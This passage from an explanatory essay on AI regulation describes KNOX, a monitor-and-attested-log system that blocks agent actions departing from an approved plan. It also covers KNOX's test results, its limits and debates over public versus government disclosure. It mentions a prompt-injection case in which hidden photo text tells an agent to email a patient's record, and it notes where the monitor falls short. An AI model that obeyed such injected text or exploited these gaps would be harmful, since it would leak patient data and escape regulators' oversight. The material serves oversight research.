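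3. A second model carries out the task. A monitor compares each action it proposes with the manifest and blocks anything that does not match. If hidden text in the photo told the system to email the patient's record to a stranger, the monitor would stop it.
4. KNOX records each permitted or blocked action in a log.
5. Several regulators can check the log independently, without access to the model.

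The log uses a hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of data that changes if the data change. For each entry *i*, KNOX computes *c*ᵢ = H(*c*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *s*ᵢ ‖ *m*ᵢ), where H is the hash function, *c*ᵢ₋₁ is the value from the entry before, *s*ᵢ is the entry's place in the order, *m*ᵢ is the entry's fingerprint, and ‖ means joining the pieces together. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so if the company deleted an entry, the final value would no longer match the one the chip had certified.

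The researchers tested KNOX on 400 scenarios across 40 simulated applications, such as email and shopping. The monitor blocked every action that departed from the plan and none that followed it. For forbidden operating-system functions, the monitor alone prevented only 74% of violations, because it cannot check what a tool does once it is running. Adding restrictions in the operating system raised this to 100%. The checks added less than 1% to the running time, excluding the overhead of the protected hardware, which was under 7% in earlier benchmarks.

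Privacy law was harder, because KNOX needs another language model to judge whether sharing a piece of information is legal. The results depended on which model was carrying out the task:

| Model carrying out the task | Illegal disclosures blocked | Legal disclosures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 90% |

With Gemma, nearly one in five illegal disclosures got through. The 100% figures are uncertain because the test set had only 75 illegal disclosures. If KNOX blocked all 75, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3.9%, at 95% confidence.

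KNOX has other limits. An attacker with physical access to the machine could defeat the protection, and one who controls the server might learn secrets from side effects such as timing. The monitor does not check the plan itself, so it will enforce a bad one. It also blocks harmless departures from the plan, which the researchers consider acceptable in a sandbox. Blocking them suits a fixed task better than a full prescription renewal, where the right next step depends on what the patient says. The experiments used publicly available models, and the tools returned placeholder answers, so nobody has yet shown that the design works for a company's secret model in a real pilot.

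KNOX checks whether a system did what it was allowed to do. It cannot determine whether renewing a patient's blood thinner was a good medical decision. It also could not confirm that a system had reached 95% agreement with physicians, because the physicians' decisions come from outside the chip. The researchers suggest that regulators could require the share of blocked actions to stay below a threshold that the regulators would choose. The log does include a fingerprint of the model, so a regulator could confirm that patients are using the version that passed the test.

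The company and the regulator could also use ordinary cryptography to show that nobody changed the pass mark after seeing the results. Before the pilot, they would publish a hash of the pass mark joined to a long random number, which would stop anyone from finding the pass mark by hashing every value from 0 to 100. After the pilot, they would reveal the pass mark and the random number, and readers could check them against the hash. This would take little work, but patients would still have to use the system during the pilot without knowing the standard.

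### Is it enough to tell the government?

Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should often prioritize public disclosure. Citizens, journalists, academics and campaign groups are often the first to notice harm from a technology, and governments have limited staff to look for it. The objections to flecainide in Utah also came from outside the Office.

Publishing safety practices can also change how companies behave. If customers and competitors can see that one company tests less than the others, that company has a reason to catch up. Bommasani and colleagues also describe how tobacco companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while paying for campaigns to cast doubt on them. They conclude that somebody independent has to check what a company discloses, because the company can distort the evidence. They accept that in some cases only a government agency or a qualified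 auditor should see the information.

Bowen and colleagues make a good case for giving the government more information than the public. Test results from before safeguards were applied, for instance, show what an attacker could get from a stolen model, and a detailed account of the tests might help somebody repeat the dangerous parts. They would therefore require companies to give their detailed results to approved government bodies and to meet a minimum standard of public reporting.

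This argument is persuasive for withholding a trick that fools an AI system or a test that involves real instructions for making a weapon, but it does not justify hiding a pass mark, which does not help an attacker. Bowen and colleagues want companies to report at least whether a model crossed specific thresholds. The audit example shows why readers also need to know what those thresholds were.

Disclosure only to the government also depends on officials using what they receive. Most of the bills that Hattingh examined let a state attorney general ask for an unredacted safety plan, but they did not require anyone to ask for it and did not specify what the official could do with it. A journalist can use a public copy without waiting for an official to take an interest.

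The choice becomes harder to reverse over time. Hattingh warns that if a law protects every trade secret without exception, companies can later argue that they invested in reliance on that protection and challenge a stricter rule as a taking of their property. A claim over a whole set of safety tests could be expensive enough to deter a state from requesting them.
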